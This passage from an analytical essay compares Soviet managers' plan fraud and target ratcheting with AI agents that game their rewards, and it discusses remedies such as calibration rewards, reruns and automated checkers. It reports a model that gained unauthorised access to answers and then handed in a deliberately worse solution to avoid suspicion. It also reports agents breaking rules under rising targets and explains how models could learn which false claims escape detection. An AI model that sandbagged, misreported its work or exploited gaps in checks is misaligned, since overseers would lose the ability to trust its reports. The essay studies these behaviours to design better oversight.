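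The researchers then ran agents for 30 periods with a memory of earlier periods, using targets that rose in one version and stayed fixed in another. Some agents that followed the rules at first began to break them as the targets rose. This resembles Harrison's finding that Soviet plan fraud increased when plans became harder to meet. However, the simulations are simplified, and some of the models were well behind the best available when the study appeared. The rates also leave out cases where an agent took no action.

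One incident looks even more like the behaviour of the Soviet managers whom investigators caught, who had usually claimed to have beaten the plan by only about 1%. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of its Claude Mythos model, which gained unauthorised access to the correct answers on a task and then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

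### Modest claims and honest doubt

If a model becomes less confident after training, it may be padding its forecasts or correcting earlier overconfidence. Damani and colleagues trained a small model on 20,000 questions in two ways. One version earned a point for each correct answer, and the other earned the same points minus the squared error of its stated confidence.

| | Correct answers only | Correct answers and calibration |
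|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar questions | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on similar questions | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on other subjects | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on other subjects | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The first version scored 0.37, the same as a model that always claimed to be certain and was right 63% of the time. The second version's more modest claims were therefore mostly honest. It got about as many answers right as the first, so it hadn't improved its calibration by giving answers that were certain to be wrong.

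This supports the combined reward as a remedy but provides little evidence about the problem. To test whether a matching reward leads models to game their forecasts, researchers would have to drop the point for correct answers and check whether the model learned to fail on purpose. The questions also had fixed answers, and the model couldn't choose easier questions. Later methods such as *RL-ARC* (2026) build on the same combination and also use the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

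Some evidence suggests that AI agents don't pad their resource estimates by default. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that models systematically underestimate how much text they will need to process to finish a job, whereas a manager protecting a budget would overestimate it. But models that gain nothing from a generous budget have no incentive to pad, so the finding doesn't show what they would do if a larger budget benefited them.

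### When an agent would hold back

An AI agent can learn to hold back results as managers do only if its current results influence the standard it faces later and its reward covers both periods.

Suppose an agent runs the shop's advertising for three months and could sell up to 120 units a month. The first target is 100, each later target equals the previous month's sales, and the agent earns a point for every month it beats the target. Selling 120 every month earns one point, because the agent can't beat a target of 120. Selling 105, then 110, then 115 earns three. Training will favour holding back if it scores the three months together, but if it scores each month as a separate task, holding back in the first month gains nothing.

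Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants a high reward in the current episode, the stretch of work that training scores together. Such an agent resembles a manager in the final year before retirement. *Fitness-Seekers* also argues that related motivations are at least as plausible, and some of those might extend beyond the current episode. Højmark and colleagues mention models that seek approval to avoid modification or gain influence later. An AI like that might hide what it can do, but this would require motives well beyond those in the ratchet models.

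The experiment with rising targets doesn't test whether agents would perform badly to keep their targets low, because its targets went up regardless of performance, to put the agents under pressure.

### How AI agents differ from managers

Users often carry out an agent's advice themselves. If the shop's engineers make the recommended change, the agent can't stop early or choose when to measure. But it can still recommend a change so simple that the engineers are bound to get it right, even if a harder one would help more. Gaming the choice of advice is harder to detect than gaming the result, because nobody sees what the rejected options would have done.

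The sales manager who forecasts 100 and stops at 100 gets a few easy weeks. An AI agent doesn't get tired, so it gains nothing from stopping unless its reward penalises long runs or a lower forecast is easier to hit exactly. In the earlier website example, padding the forecast helps the agent only because the result is uncertain. If the change always cut loading times by exactly 30%, predicting and delivering 30% would score as well as predicting and delivering 20%.

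Agents sometimes stop early anyway. The trade publication R&D World describes an AI research agent that declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. In the same tests, another agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, which left about 100 hours it couldn't use. Neither case looks like a calculated attempt to save effort.

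Small rewards may influence AI agents more than people. The business owners who could win a gift card for an accurate revenue forecast also had a business to run, whereas a model in training has only its score. If nothing else in the score offsets it, even a small reward for matching the forecast can shape what the model learns, provided that training can distinguish the reward from noise.

However, a model may ignore an incentive that appears only in its instructions. Besides Su's result, Nabi and colleagues found no benefit from telling coding agents about an enforced limit on how much text they could process. The agents solved 57.9% of tasks when they knew the limit and 60.7% when the instructions contained an unrelated sentence instead. They solved 53.5% with no extra sentence, so without the unrelated sentence as a comparison, knowing the limit would have appeared to help. A bonus plan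 can change a manager's behaviour the day it arrives, but an AI agent's behaviour probably depends more on the rewards used in training than on those described in its instructions. The two studies used only a few models and short tasks, though.

Training may also make models less cautious than Weitzman's risk-averse directors. Training usually rewards a higher average score, so a model has less reason to accept a lower average to reduce risk.

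### Which remedies become easier or harder

Truth-inducing formulas should be easier to use with AI agents than with Soviet directors. The directors had to guess whether planners would keep the rules, but a model in training doesn't have to believe a promise in the same way, because the training applies the formula to every attempt. Suppose the website agent earns a point for each percentage point it cuts from loading times and loses 0.3 for each point by which it misses its prediction. Predicting 30% and doing its best now earns 27 on average, while predicting 20% and stopping there earns 20. The formula still fails if the agent can fake the measurement.

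Developers can also rerun a case, which no company can do with a sales quarter. They can restore the website from a backup and set other copies of the agent to work on it, rewarding some only for the site's speed and others for matching their forecasts. If the first group cuts load time by 30% on average and the second group all stop at 20%, overseers can estimate that about 30% was attainable and that the second group held back. The estimate can be too low, because every copy may overlook the same improvement or the copies may all hold back together, as branches can. The method also works only where developers can recreate the situation, which they can't do with a product launch.

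Getting the forecast from someone else also becomes more attractive, because the outsider no longer has to be poorly informed. A second copy of the agent, given the same files but no power to change the website, has nearly as much information as the first and can't make its forecast come true.

Agents' reports are in some ways easier to check than managers', because agents leave detailed logs. The file-opening study depended on these logs, and so did the discovery that Fable 5 was fishing for good results. But logs don't show everything an agent takes into account. In training runs of Claude Opus 4.8 where neither the task nor the model mentioned grading, a monitor of the model's internal activity still found signs that it was taking a grader into account about 5% of the time, according to Anthropic's figures in Højmark and colleagues.

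Automated checkers have improved quickly. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well models find errors in research papers on public policy. The best models went from catching about 30% of errors to catching 99% in the eighteen months to July 2026. The minimum cost of catching half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

Better detection greatly reduces the penalty needed to make honesty the better strategy. Suppose an agent that has failed gets no points for admitting it and one point for claiming success, unless a checker catches the false claim. If the checker catches a share c of false claims and deducts P points for each one it catches, lying scores (1 − c) − cP on average. Honesty scores higher when P exceeds (1 − c)/c. At 30% detection, the penalty has to be more than about 2.3 points, and at 99% about a hundredth of a point is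 enough.

Chan proposed something similar for human experts, which was to pay them a fixed salary regardless of the outcome and fine them when an audit finds a forecast that departs from the truth. But Chan couldn't see how to fine an algorithm. Developers can deduct points during training, but after release a fine has no effect on a model unless they use what they find to train it further, and a model has no career to lose if it is fired.

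The average detection rate can also be misleading. A dishonest manager rarely knows which claims an auditor will miss, but a model that makes thousands of reports in training can learn this from its scores, even if nobody intends it to. If the 1% of false claims that go undetected are all of one kind, such as claims about results that aren't logged, training will reward that kind of claim. Developers can limit the damage by keeping some checks out of training and using them only to inspect the finished model.
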